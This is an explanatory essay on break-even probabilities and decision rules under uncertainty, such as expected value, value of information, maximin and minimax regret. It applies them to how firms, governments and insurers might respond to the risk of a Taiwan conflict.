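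The break-even probability, above which an action is worth its cost, depends on two sums of money. Suppose an action costs *C* and would avert a loss of *A* in a conflict. The firm pays *C* whatever happens, but it saves *A* only if there is a conflict, which has probability *p*. On average it saves *p* × *A*, so it should act when *p* × *A* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*A*.

This is why the electronics firm that could avoid a $1 billion loss by spending $50 million had a break-even probability of 5%.

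### From weather forecasts to regulation

Weather forecasters have used this rule for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 work by Ångström. In the simplest version, protection averts the whole loss, so the break-even probability is the cost of protection divided by the loss. Richardson lists ratios that researchers have estimated for real businesses: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At a 6% chance of damaging weather, it is therefore worth protecting an orchard but not gritting the roads.

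Users' ratios differ so much that no single yes-or-no warning suits them all. Richardson found that yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead had up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts for users with a ratio of about 0.3, but no value for users with a ratio below 0.2. Probabilities from the same forecasting centre helped a much wider range of users, since each could apply their own threshold. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, had already suggested that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable, without making them more accurate, by communicating them in a better form. Similarly, an analyst who tells every firm "we don't expect an invasion" gives little help to a firm whose break-even probability is 1%.

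Regulators use the rule in reverse, because they often know what a regulation costs but not how much good it will do. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, calls this break-even analysis. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In one of his examples, a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and a regulation to make one less likely costs $5 billion. The regulation breaks even if it has a 0.5% chance of averting a crisis. Officials may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 0.5% than to estimate it.

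Sunstein admits that break-even analysis can be little more than a hunch if officials can't set even a lower or an upper limit on the benefits. A band provides those limits. The firm should act if the whole band is above the break-even probability, and shouldn't if the whole band is below it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead even if nobody can say which figures in that range are more likely. A more precise estimate is useful only when the break-even probability falls inside the band.

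### A firm with a band of 3–12%

Take a firm that would lose $500 million in a conflict over Taiwan within the next five years. Its forecaster gives a band of 3–12% for that period. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

A contingency plan costs $2 million and would avert $150 million of the loss. It breaks even at a probability of 2/150, or 1.3%. The whole band is above that, so the firm should adopt the plan, and its directors don't need to settle whether the chance is 4% or 9%.

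Moving production costs $60 million and would avert $400 million in losses, so compared with doing nothing, it breaks even at a probability of 60/400, or 15%. But the firm can have the plan for $2 million, so it should compare moving with the plan. Moving costs $58 million more and averts $250 million more, so it breaks even at 58/250, or 23%. The whole band is below 23%, so the firm should stay.

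Comparing each option only with doing nothing can lead to an expensive mistake. At a probability of 18%, moving is better than doing nothing by $12 million on average, so a director who forgot the contingency plan would vote to move, even though the plan is better than moving by $13 million.

If moving costs only $20 million, it costs $18 million more than the plan and still averts $250 million more in losses. It then breaks even at a probability of 18/250, or 7.2%, which is inside the band.

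| Option | Cost now | Loss left in a conflict | Average total cost at 3% | At 7.5% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $500m | $15.0m | $37.5m | $60.0m |
| Contingency plan | $2m | $350m | $12.5m | $28.25m | $44.0m |
| Move for $20m | $20m | $100m | $23.0m | $27.5m | $32.0m |
| Move for $60m | $60m | $100m | $63.0m | $67.5m | $72.0m |

The firm has to compare the options at the same probability. The plan is cheaper on average than doing nothing at every probability in the band, even though the cost ranges overlap. The plan's average cost runs from $12.5 million to $44 million, and the cost of doing nothing runs from $15 million to $60 million. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes a strict test, interval dominance, under which neither option beats the other if their ranges overlap. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses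 the more sensible test for a clear case: one option is "objectively rational" compared with another if it is at least as good on every probability in the set.

The probability and the money also have to cover the same period. A chance of 3–12% over five years is roughly 0.6–2.5% a year. A manager who compared that yearly band with the plan's five-year break-even of 1.3% would doubt a plan that is clearly worth having.

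The break-even probability can also be uncertain, because it depends on the firm's estimate of its losses. If moving averts between $200 million and $300 million more in losses than the plan, the $20 million move breaks even at between 6% and 9%. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found a similar spread for a proposal to require stricter identity documents at US land borders. To be worth its cost, the proposal had to reduce expected losses from terrorism by 7% to 13%, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. When they halved their estimate of terrorism losses, the required reduction doubled to between 14% and 26%. A firm that has estimated the probability of war much more carefully than its losses should probably look at the losses again.

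### What it is worth to know more

The value of information is how much the firm would gain, on average, by learning something before choosing. Suppose its forecaster thinks 3% and 12% are equally likely to be the right probability. The average is 7.5%, slightly above the break-even of 7.2%, so the $20 million move is better than the plan by only $0.75 million.

If the firm could first learn which figure was right, it would adopt the plan at 3%, with an average cost of $12.5 million, and move at 12%, with an average cost of $32 million. The average of the two is $22.25 million, compared with $27.5 million if it moves without finding out. The information is therefore worth $5.25 million. All of that value comes from the case where the right figure is 3%, because moving would then cost $10.5 million more than the plan.

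A study that settled the question would be worth $5.25 million to the firm. No real study would do that, so $5.25 million is the most the firm should pay. A study that picks the right figure 80% of the time is worth $3 million, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth $0.75 million. A study that is right less than about 53% of the time is worth nothing, because the firm should move regardless of which figure it favours.

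Learning more about the probability also has no value when moving costs $60 million, because the contingency plan is better at both 3% and 12%. Before paying for another report on Beijing's intentions, a firm should ask whether any plausible finding would change what it does.

Even if the firm knew the exact probability of war, it wouldn't know whether a war would happen. Knowing that for certain would save it $18.5 million on average, because it would move only when a war was coming. Forecasters can't offer that certainty, so the firm should be suspicious of any report priced as if they could.

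### Rules for a band that contains the break-even

Most firms will have to choose without learning which end of the band is right. They can act on the best estimate if it is the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible, but that average depends on how likely the forecaster thinks each part of the band is. If only the two ends are possible and they are equally likely, the average is 7.5% and the firm should move. If ranges with the same ratio of top to bottom are equally likely instead, as in the earlier band of 2–8%, the average is 6.5% and the firm should keep the plan. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to treat all probabilities as equally likely merely because nobody knows which is right.

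That criticism is fair, but the mistake it could cause here is small. The wrong choice costs the firm an average of $2.5 million for each percentage point between the right probability and the break-even of 7.2%. At 6.5%, moving would cost only about $1.8 million more than the plan. An average close to the break-even is hard to act on with confidence, but someone with the same information is unlikely to think either choice foolish.

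A more cautious firm could assume the worst end of the band. At 12%, the $20 million move has an average cost of $32 million and the plan $44 million, so the firm moves. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* gives this worst-case rule its standard mathematical form, but it derives the set of probabilities from a person's own choices. Those choices reflect caution as well as evidence, so a forecaster's band is not necessarily the right set to use.

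The worst-end rule is less cautious than the older maximin rule, under which the firm would ignore probabilities and compare only the worst outcomes. Under maximin, the firm would plan as if war were certain and pay up to $252 million to move, even if the chance of war were one in a million.

A serious problem with assuming the worst end is that it rewards wide bands. If the forecaster becomes less sure and widens the band from 3–12% to 1–25%, the firm moves, because at 25% even the $60 million move is slightly better than the plan. On average, the firm gains $4.5 million if the right figure is 25% but wastes $55.5 million if it is 1%. A consultant who sells relocations could win the contract by raising the top of the band, and a forecaster who is afraid of missing a war has a reason to do the same. The rule also ignores the lower end, so bands of 0–12% and 11–12% lead to the same choice.

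Planning for the worst case, or maximin, makes more sense in special circumstances. Sunstein cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it suited situations in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little for gains above a guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. A firm with a band of 3–12% has some idea of the probability, and it probably cares about $20 million. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one gives up by guarding against it. The firm would give up a great deal by making the $60 million move.

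The firm could instead choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the cost of its choice and the cost of the best choice for the true probability. Its regret could reach $10.5 million if it moves for $20 million and the true probability is 3%, but $12 million if it keeps the plan and the true probability is 12%, so it moves. With only two options, as here, this is the same as acting on the midpoint of the band.

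The result is different if the firm can move part of its production. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that a planner who minimises regret and can divide people between two treatments will assign some people to each. The planner then makes both kinds of mistake, but each is smaller. By the same reasoning, the firm should move 53% of its production and keep the contingency plan for the rest, which reduces its largest regret to $5.6 million. This assumes that costs and savings are proportional to the share moved. A second factory has fixed costs, so moving half the production might well cost more than half of $20 million.

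When a firm minimises regret, adding an option that it rejects can change which of the other options it picks. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) examines this odd flaw in detail. Suppose the owner of a Taiwanese warehouse offers the firm $5 million to keep all its stock there, which would rule out the contingency plan. If the firm accepted, its average cost would be $10 million at a probability of 3% and $55 million at 12%.

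| Option | Regret at 3% | Regret at 12% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the offer: plan | $0 | $12m | $12m |
| Without the offer: move | $10.5m | $0 | $10.5m |
| With the offer: plan | $2.5m | $12m | $12m |
| With the offer: move | $13m | $0 | $13m |
| With the offer: accept it | $0 | $23m | $23m |

The firm would move if it had no offer. The offer leads it to prefer the plan to moving, even though it rejects the offer and neither the plan nor the move has changed. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing for public contracts could exploit this effect. A warehouse owner who wants the firm to stay could do the same by making an offer he expects it to refuse.

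They also show that the answer depends on very few of the scenarios a planner lists. When the planner has one quantity to set, such as the share of production to move, at most two scenarios determine the result. In the firm's case these are the two ends of the band, which are usually the figures the forecaster has thought about least. Planners like the rule because they don't have to choose probabilities, but their choice of scenarios may be just as arbitrary.

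Minimising regret does much less harm than minimising the worst cost when one scenario is bad whatever the planner does. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on simple problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and random costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 for minimising regret, 0.343 for minimising the worst cost, and 0.325 for picking the option with the lowest average cost.

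The last approach is to adopt the plan now and decide about moving later. If the firm learns after a year whether 3% or 12% is right, it can avoid moving unnecessarily. But it is exposed during that year, when the risk is about 2.5% if the five-year figure is 12%, and if it does move, it will have paid for the plan as well. Allowing for both, waiting saves the firm about $1.3 million compared with moving now, much less than the $5.25 million that knowing the right figure immediately would be worth. If the price of moving rose by $3 million in the meantime, waiting would be the worse choice. Such a rise is quite plausible, since news that alarms this firm will alarm others, and they will all want the same factory space abroad.

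Waiting is a poor idea if the firm is unlikely to learn anything. Sunstein adds that the missing information that makes officials want to wait also makes it hard for them to work out what would be lost by waiting. A firm can at least avoid delaying indefinitely if, before it starts to wait, it writes down the date of its next decision and the probability at which it will move. It can also take cheap first steps, such as getting permits for a site abroad, that would shorten a later move.

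If a firm could survive the loss, acting on the average seems the best of these approaches. It uses the whole band, and a seller of warehouses or relocations can't change the result by adding an option that the firm doesn't want. The firm can still use the worst end to check whether it could go bankrupt.

### Ruin, lives, warning and a war that never comes

The simple break-even rule assumes that a loss of $500 million is 500 times as bad as a loss of $1 million. That is reasonable for a road-gritting crew, which makes the same decision every winter night and cares about the total bill, and for a large company with many separate risks, none of which could ruin it.

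For a smaller firm, a large loss is worse than its size in dollars suggests. A common way to model this is to treat every halving of the firm's wealth as equally bad. If the firm is worth $600 million, the break-even probability then falls from 7.2% to 4.4% for the $20 million move, and from 23% to 15% for the $60 million move. The cheaper move now looks better across most of the band, but the firm should still refuse the expensive one. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies might disagree, because one firm's ruin matters less to them than to its managers.

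Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, finds the same effect in a model of repeated warnings. In one example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 on average, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. To minimize the average loss, the user should accept false alarms on 8% of the days when nothing happens. To limit the rare, very large monthly losses, the user should accept false alarms on 23% of those days.

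Irreversible losses can count for or against moving. The firm may never replace a factory destroyed by a missile, but if it moves and the risk then fades, it may not get back its engineers or its place in the local supply chain. So irreversibility is a reason to move early only when the damage from a conflict would be harder to undo than the move.

The calculation can include lives, though many people dislike including them. Sunstein explains the usual American method. If people will pay about $90 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them will together pay $9 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies used about that figure in 2014. Suppose a conflict would kill ten employees at the Taiwan factory despite the plan, and moving would save them. Moving then averts another $90 million in losses, so the $20 million move breaks even at a probability of 5.3% instead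 of 7.2%.

One objection to these figures is that they come largely from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are. A director who won't put a price on a life can instead calculate how much the firm would pay for each life saved. If the chance of conflict is 3%, moving costs $10.5 million more than it saves in money and saves 0.3 lives on average, which works out at $35 million per life. The directors can then decide whether they are willing to pay that. They may also feel that an employer owes more than a stranger would to people it sends to a dangerous place.

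The value of a contingency plan depends on how much warning the firm gets. The plan might prevent $250 million in losses if the firm has a month to ship stock out and $100 million if it doesn't. With a one-in-three chance of a month's warning, the average is the $150 million used above. If that chance rises to two in three, the average rises to $200 million, and the break-even probability for the $20 million move rises from 7.2% to 9%. With no chance of warning, the break-even is 6%. A firm that expects a surprise attack therefore has more reason to move than one that expects a slow build-up, even if both give the same probability of war.

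Warnings can also be wrong. If the firm expects to carry out the plan once in response to a false alarm, at a cost of $3 million, the plan's total cost rises to $5 million. Its break-even probability rises from 1.3% to 3.3%, which is just inside the band.

The firm estimates an 88–97% chance of no conflict within five years, so it should examine what avoidance would cost in that case. If production abroad costs $4 million a year more than in Taiwan, that adds $20 million over five years to the $20 million price of the move, and the break-even probability of conflict rises to 15%, above the firm's whole 3–12% band. The new site will also have its own floods, strikes and political risks. A contingency plan is more likely than a move to be useful without a war, since stock in another country also helps after an earthquake. If that saves the firm $1 million on average, it halves the plan's net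 cost.

### Prevention changes the probability itself

Moving a factory out of Taiwan protects the factory but doesn't make a war less likely. Prevention does, or tries to, for example through stronger defences or an agreement between governments. It needs a different calculation, because the probability is no longer a fixed number to compare with a threshold. If a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, it is worth having when

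(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a war would cost a country $500 billion and a deterrence programme costs $5 billion. To be worth the money, the programme has to lower the probability of war by at least one percentage point, whatever the starting probability. If the chance of war is 12%, it must remove a twelfth of the risk; if the chance is 3%, it must remove a third. Removing a third is presumably harder, so the starting probability still matters. But the government mainly needs to know how much the programme would lower the probability, and it can't learn that from a forecast of war.

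LaTourrette and Willis point out that the border proposal would need to achieve their break-even figure of 7% to 13%, and may not do so. They also warn that terrorists can respond to better security at one target by attacking another, which moves the risk without reducing it. Something similar could happen over Taiwan. Defences against a landing might lower the chance of an invasion from 4% to 2% but raise the chance of a blockade from 5% to 6%. If an invasion would cost $500 billion and a blockade $200 billion, the defences would avert an average loss of $8 billion, but an analyst who looked only at invasions would calculate $10 billion. A measure that Beijing saw as a step towards Taiwanese independence could even raise the overall risk.

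A single firm has little reason to pay to help prevent a war over Taiwan, because it would bear the whole cost and get a tiny share of the benefit. Its leaving Taiwan would also be too small a change to affect what Beijing does. If most of Taiwan's large manufacturers left, Beijing's decisions might be affected, because a war would then do less damage to the world economy and other countries might be less willing to help prevent it.

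When a decision could change the probability, the forecaster should give two figures, such as a 5% chance of war if the government adopts the programme and 7% if it doesn't. Only one of them can be scored, because the government will either adopt the programme or not. If it does, and there is no war, critics may say that the 7% was a false alarm and the money was wasted, though a single outcome is weak evidence for that.

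## How governments, firms and insurers act on the risk of a Taiwan conflict

Governments have mostly responded to the risk of a Taiwan conflict with contingency plans, while chipmakers and insurers have cut part of their exposure. Investors can leave most easily, because they can sell shares in minutes, while a chipmaker needs years to build a factory elsewhere. Each decision is some evidence of how likely the people who made it thought a conflict was, since an action is worth its cost only if that probability is above a break-even level. Cheap actions, such as contingency plans, are weak evidence because they are worth taking at almost any probability.

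### Evacuation plans and a booklet

In March 2025 Japan's government published a plan to move about 110,000 residents and 10,000 tourists off the Sakishima islands, the part of Okinawa Prefecture closest to Taiwan. Ships, ferries and aircraft would take 20,000 people a day to Kyushu and Yamaguchi, finishing in six days, according to The Nation's *Japan shows evacuation plan for Taiwan contingency* (2025). The government cited a worsening security situation but did not specify the emergency, as Arab News' *Japan releases evacuation plan for islets near Taiwan* (2025) points out. That omission would be a serious fault in a forecast, but it does less harm in a plan because the islanders would need the same ferries before an invasion, a blockade or a missile attack.

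Japanese officials ran tabletop exercises on evacuating Okinawa's remote islands for several years and will hold the first field drill in January 2027 (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Field Evacuation Drill Planned for Okinawa Remote Islands*). Suppose the planning and drills cost $10 million and would save 1,000 lives in a war (both figures are illustrative). At the $9 million per life that US agencies have used, they break even if the probability of war is about 0.1%. On these figures, they are worth funding whether the probability is 1% or 4%, so officials didn't need to know which it was.

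Critics doubt the plan would work. Brasor (2025), in *Media watch*, notes that it leaves out Okinawa's main island, whose 1.46 million people would take 72 days to evacuate. The German broadcaster DW reports that in an earlier drill, the authorities asked about 1.4 million people on and around that island to shelter indoors rather than evacuate.

In November 2025, Taiwan's government began delivering a 32-page printed guide, *In Case of Crisis*, to nearly 10 million households. It covers emergency bags, air-raid sirens and first aid, and warns that any claim of surrender during an invasion is false. Shen Wei-chih, a defence official, said people should prepare in peacetime so that they know what to do in a crisis (Taipei Times, 2025). Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2025) also wants the guide to strengthen "the will to defend".

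An opposition legislator put the cost of Taiwan's crisis guide at more than NT$60 million ($1.9 million), according to Inquirer's *Taiwan issues 'crisis' guide on preparing for Chinese attack* (2025). That is about 19 US cents per household. If a life is valued at $9 million, the guide has to save 0.21 lives on average to be worth the money. The table is based on the assumption that the guide stays useful for five years and helps only in an invasion. The yearly probabilities are the earlier estimate for 2027 and the two ends of that estimate's band.

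| Yearly chance of an invasion | Chance within five years | Lives the guide must save in an invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 21 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 4 |
| 4% | 18% | 1 |

Even at the lowest probability, the guide would have to save only 21 lives in a country of 23 million people, so a more precise forecast would hardly have changed the decision to print it. The weak figure is the number of lives the guide would save, which nobody has measured. One resident told the news agency AFP that he would probably throw the guide away because the advice is all online. The government had published earlier versions online, so printing the guide is worth the cost only if it reaches people who would not have looked there, such as the elderly in rural areas. The value of $9 million per life is also an American figure, and with a third of that value the guide would have to save 64 lives at the lowest probability.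 But it could also save lives in an earthquake, even if China never attacks.

European governments have done less, although they have a lot to lose. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the EU about $2 trillion in the first year. If the yearly chance of such a war is 0.5% (an illustrative figure), a measure that averted 1% of the damage would be worth up to $100 million a year, or up to $20 million if the chance is 0.1%.

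The China commission of Germany's parliament has proposed yearly "geoeconomic stress tests" with business associations and systemically important firms, according to *Bundestagskommission will Taiwan-Krisenpläne für Unternehmen* (2026). The tests would probably cost less than either sum. Building a second European chip industry would cost far more, and the difference between a probability of 0.1% and one of 0.5% matters for that decision.

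It is hard to tell how well European firms have prepared. In an EU survey, 64% of firms said they were ready for geopolitical risks, including 73% of large firms but less than half of small and medium-sized ones (The Brussels Times, *EU report reveals sharp divide in business preparedness for geopolitical risks*, 2026). But a study described in the German news item *Studie* (2026) found European companies poorly prepared for an escalation between China and Taiwan. Both findings could be right, since a firm that has planned for tariffs may not have planned for a blockade.

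### Factories, insurance and shares

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is probably making the largest partial reduction in exposure. In March 2025 it announced another $100 billion for factories and other facilities in Arizona, bringing its planned investment there to $165 billion. But Blachier (2026), in *Europe's chip de-risking has no energy chapter*, still puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips above 90%.

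TSMC's $165 billion investment is very weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a war is. TSMC also wanted to be near its American customers, and Washington was offering subsidies and threatening tariffs. Suppose a tenth of the money, $16.5 billion, is the extra cost of locating the factories outside Taiwan, and they would save the company $300 billion in a war. The break-even probability of war is then 5.5%, but it falls to zero if the subsidies and customers already justify the factories.

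TSMC's customers don't behave as if they expect a war soon. At a Taipei trade show in June 2026, Nvidia, Intel and the South Korean group SK praised Taiwan as a hub of the global supply chain. Taiwanese and Chinese coastguards faced off at sea on the last day of the show, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military hovered as global executives flocked to Taiwan tech show* (2026).

Insurers began to cut their exposure earlier. A broker at Marsh told Carrier Management (2023) that the cover available for places like Taiwan had fallen by perhaps half or more. Some insurers excluded Taiwan from political-risk policies, and many were trying to reduce their total exposure to China and Taiwan, according to Claims Journal's *Lloyd’s of London Leads Insurers Tightening Taiwan Cover as Conflict Risks Rise* (2023). Aircraft insurers raised their rates for war cover and offered less protection against confiscation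 (BusinessLIVE, 2023).

Charging higher premiums doesn't solve insurers' main problem, which is that one war could bring all the claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 factories for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year. The expected claims are $10 million. If the risk is from separate fires, the chance of claims above $50 million is less than 0.1%. If the risk is from a single war that would destroy every factory, there is a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. An insurer with $500 million could survive almost any year of fires, but the war would bankrupt it, so it limits how many factories it covers in one place. Learning that the chance of war was 0.5% instead of 1% would halve the fair premium but might not change the limit.

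Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, avoided the risk by selling all its shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It held about $4.1 billion of them in September 2022, sold 86% by the end of the year and the rest by the following March. Buffett told shareholders in May 2023 that TSMC was an excellent company but that he didn't like its location.

A shareholder can replace TSMC with another company the same day, so selling costs only the difference in expected returns. If TSMC would return two percentage points a year more than the best alternative in peacetime, and a war would wipe out 90% of its value, selling breaks even when the probability of war is about 2% a year. With a one-point advantage, the break-even probability is about 1%. Reasonable estimates fall on both sides of these figures, so a more precise forecast could have changed Buffett's decision to sell. TSMC's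 shares had roughly tripled by late 2025, so selling was expensive. But they rose because of demand for AI chips, and we can't tell from a few years of peace whether he misjudged the risk of war.

### Do investors overstate the risk?

On 8 October 2026 Michael DeSombre, the US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told CNBC that people were "overpricing the risk" of a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. According to the Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026), he thought markets had made too much of reports that Xi Jinping had ordered the People's Liberation Army to be ready by 2027, and he expected deterrence to hold. He called Xi a "rational actor" who would not attack if he realised that an attack was impossible or would have substantial consequences.

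Liu also thinks many observers overstate the likelihood of war over Taiwan. The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, gives Beijing another reason for caution. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which showed how easily a blocked sea route can hurt an economy that depends on trade. The Washington Times' *Hormuz blockade offers hard lessons for trade-reliant China* (2026) calls this particularly sobering for China, the world's biggest exporter.

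The same war also supports the opposite view. Leonard writes that it has depleted American weapons stocks, while President Donald Trump has cast doubt on whether he would support Taiwan. Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics told Leonard that deterrence "may be at its weakest point in years". *近半全球供應鏈高管示警 中國恐於2030年前對台動武* (何, 2026) reports that nearly half of 100 supply-chain executives expect China to take military action against Taiwan before 2030.

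Some of this disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different events. DeSombre was talking about the period to 2027, and the executives about the period to 2030, which includes the years after Taiwan's 2028 election. "Military action" can also mean a blockade. A Stanford scholar quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. must counter China gray-zone pressure* (2026) wants governments to prepare for a crisis that grows out of coercion short of war, as well as for full-scale conflict. Investors could be too worried about an invasion and not worried enough about such a crisis. The "nearly half" figure is also a share of executives rather than a probability of war.

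DeSombre gave neither the probability he thinks investors have in mind nor his own, so nobody can check the claim directly. Inferring a probability from share prices is also difficult, because prices depend on how much investors would value money in a war as well as on how likely they think war is. Suppose a Taiwanese share would be worth $100 if there were no risk of war, would fall to $20 in a war, and trades at $96. Dividing the $4 discount by the $80 loss gives a probability of 5%. But Bloomberg Economics expects world output to shrink by more than 8% in the worst case, so investors would lose the $80 when they were already poorer. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to them then, the same share price would mean they put the probability of war at only 2.6%. People pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim for much the same reason. The discount can therefore look too large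 even when nobody has misjudged the risk.

DeSombre is probably right about an invasion before the end of 2027, since the US intelligence agencies see no current plan for one. The case is much weaker for later years, because deterrence could erode by then. An official whose job includes deterring Beijing also has a reason to sound confident about deterrence.

### Triggers and staged commitments

A firm that can't settle this dispute can commit in stages. It chooses in advance a few events that would make war more likely and ties an action to each. How much an event should raise the firm's estimate of the chance of war depends on how often that event comes before wars and how often it happens without a war following. The table starts from a 1% chance of war in the coming year, and the percentages in its second and third columns are illustrative.

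| Trigger | Chance of seeing it a month before a war | Chance of seeing it in a year without war | Chance of war once it appears | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers withdraw war cover | 60% | 5% | 11% | Ship spare stock abroad |
| China requisitions civilian ferries | 70% | 2% | 26% | Send home foreign staff and families |
| China calls up reservists | 70% | 1% | 41% | Close the site and pay staff to stay at home |

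Each action should have a break-even probability below the figure in the fourth column. Definitions matter as much here as in a forecasting question. For example, China's armed forces already use civilian ferries in exercises, so the firm has to specify how many ferries and for how long. If a year passes with no call-up of reservists, the estimate for that year should fall only to 0.3%, because a war could start with less than a month's notice.

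Insurance is a less reliable trigger than it seems. Insurers restricted cover for Taiwan from the third quarter of 2022, and no war followed. At Hormuz, the sharpest changes came after the fighting began. The war with Iran broke out on 28 February 2026, and attackers had targeted more than ten ships by 6 March, according to S&P Global's *Marine insurers seek solutions as Gulf shipping threats evolve* (2026). Kennedys' *Iran War triggers a reshaped marine insurance risk landscape* describes broad cancellations of war cover, which shipowners could reinstate only at higher premiums. The US government then offered to back insurance for ships in the strait, according to the World Economic Forum's *How war in the Middle East is turning governments into insurers* (2026).

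The withdrawal was temporary. S&P Global reports that on 19 June, a day after a preliminary peace agreement, the insurer Chubb and partners at Lloyd's launched cover of up to $200 million for ships and liabilities and $200 million for cargo. A firm that relied on insurers' withdrawal as a warning of war could have learned of the war from the news first.

Japan's evacuation plan shows how much harder it is to decide when to act than to write a plan. The government intends to start moving people if a contingency "appears imminent", according to The Japan Times (2024), but officials will have to judge when that is. Brasor gives the average price of a hotel in Kyushu as ¥15,000 a night. At that price per person, housing 110,000 islanders for a month would cost ¥49.5 billion, or about $330 million at 150 yen to the dollar. If leaving would save 1,000 lives in a war, the evacuation breaks even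 when the probability of war is 3.7%. If it would save 100, the break-even probability is 37%. Including transport and lost business would raise both figures. A more precise forecast was of little use to officials writing the plan, but it could affect whether they carry it out.

A trigger is useless if it comes too late for the action. Denzel (2026), in *Japan's Most Dangerous Military Constraint Is Time*, describes a 2022 wargame in which American forces in Japan had to disperse before the first missiles arrived. The participants believed that Japan could grant emergency access to private land only after an attack, which would have been too late. Then one of them noticed that existing law gave the cabinet an earlier option. Before a crisis, firms can check whether their own permits, contracts and board rules would let them act in time.

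Suppose a firm needs five days to confirm a trigger, three for its board to approve the response and twenty to ship its stock. That makes 28 days, so a trigger that usually comes two weeks before a war is too late. Approving the response in advance saves three days. Keeping half the stock abroad permanently might save ten more, but the firm would pay for that every year. It would still need 15 days, so it would have to find an earlier trigger or move less stock.

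On 17 January 2026 a Chinese military drone flew over Pratas. Leonard reports that EU officials had rehearsed exactly this kind of trigger three years earlier, but had no response when it happened. In a major escalation they would have only hours to respond, and a decision would need the agreement of all 27 member countries, including Cyprus, which routinely vetoes any discussion of Taiwan.

A conflict can also block every firm's exit at the same time. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the aircraft-leasing company AerCap could not recover many of the planes it had leased to Russian airlines. It claimed $2.051 billion, but its war-risk insurance was limited to $1.2 billion, as Stewarts' *War and Political Risk The Policyholder Review* (2026) explains. In Taiwan, every firm with a similar plan would want the same ships and flights in the same week. A firm can pay to reserve shipping space,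 but the reservation would be of little use if the port were shut. Firms that stayed might soon lose power, since Blachier puts the island's reserves of liquefied natural gas at about eleven days of consumption.

### Planning from scenarios instead of probabilities

Some planners think it is a mistake to start from a probability at all. Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, reviewed the main forecasting methods and concluded that every one of them is weak on rare, high-impact events. They give six causes:

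1. There are too few similar events to learn from.
2. The past events may be out of date, or include no extreme cases.
3. Statistical models can rest on false assumptions, for example that extreme changes are vanishingly rare.
4. Forecasters can mistake a correlation for a cause.
5. Forecasters overrate vivid events and underrate ones they have never seen.
6. Forecasters can get so used to one view of a problem that they ask the wrong question.

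Blachier's complaint about Europe's chip policy is an example of the last cause. The EU's proposed new chips law would monitor factory capacity, materials and equipment, but not Taiwan's electricity supply, which its chip factories need to run. Forecasting an invasion more accurately would not reveal that gap.

The methods that help with one cause tend to fail on another. Breaking a rare event into more likely steps makes each step easier to judge, but the steps depend on the forecaster's theory of how the event would happen. Prediction markets respond quickly to news, but somebody must think of an event before anyone can bet on it. Goodwin and Wright are more hopeful about the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and revise, but in practice most Delphi studies share only the estimates, not the reasons.

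Scenario planning replaces the probability with a set of stories about the future. In the version Goodwin and Wright describe, managers list the uncertainties they face and group the ones that are causally linked. They pick the two groups that are most uncertain and would affect the organisation most, and imagine two outcomes for each. They write an account of how each of the four combinations could come about, then test every option against all four. The scenarios are not forecasts, since any one story has practically no chance of coming true in all its details.

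For a firm in Taiwan, the two uncertainties might be whether China stops the island's shipping and whether the United States and its allies ban trade with China. A director who had planned to move production from Taiwan to mainland China would see, without estimating any probabilities, that the new factory would be cut off from its customers in two of the four scenarios.

European officials made a similar discovery in one of their exercises on Taiwan, reported by Leonard. In the scenario, Taiwan's chip exports fell by half, and the Europeans were confident their economies would cope. The Taiwanese and American delegates then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan depends on it for military support. The exercise corrected the Europeans' view of how much they would lose, which a better estimate of the probability of war could not have done.

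Scenario planning also has weaknesses, as Goodwin and Wright acknowledge. One of them helped run a scenario exercise at a large European bank a few months before the American sub-prime mortgage crisis. The directors didn't foresee the crisis, and the bank was considering lending more in that market. Goodwin and Wright therefore suggest inviting outsiders with contrary views, or starting from a disastrous result and working back to its possible causes. They found only one study of whether scenario planning improves a company's performance, and it received too few replies to support any conclusion.

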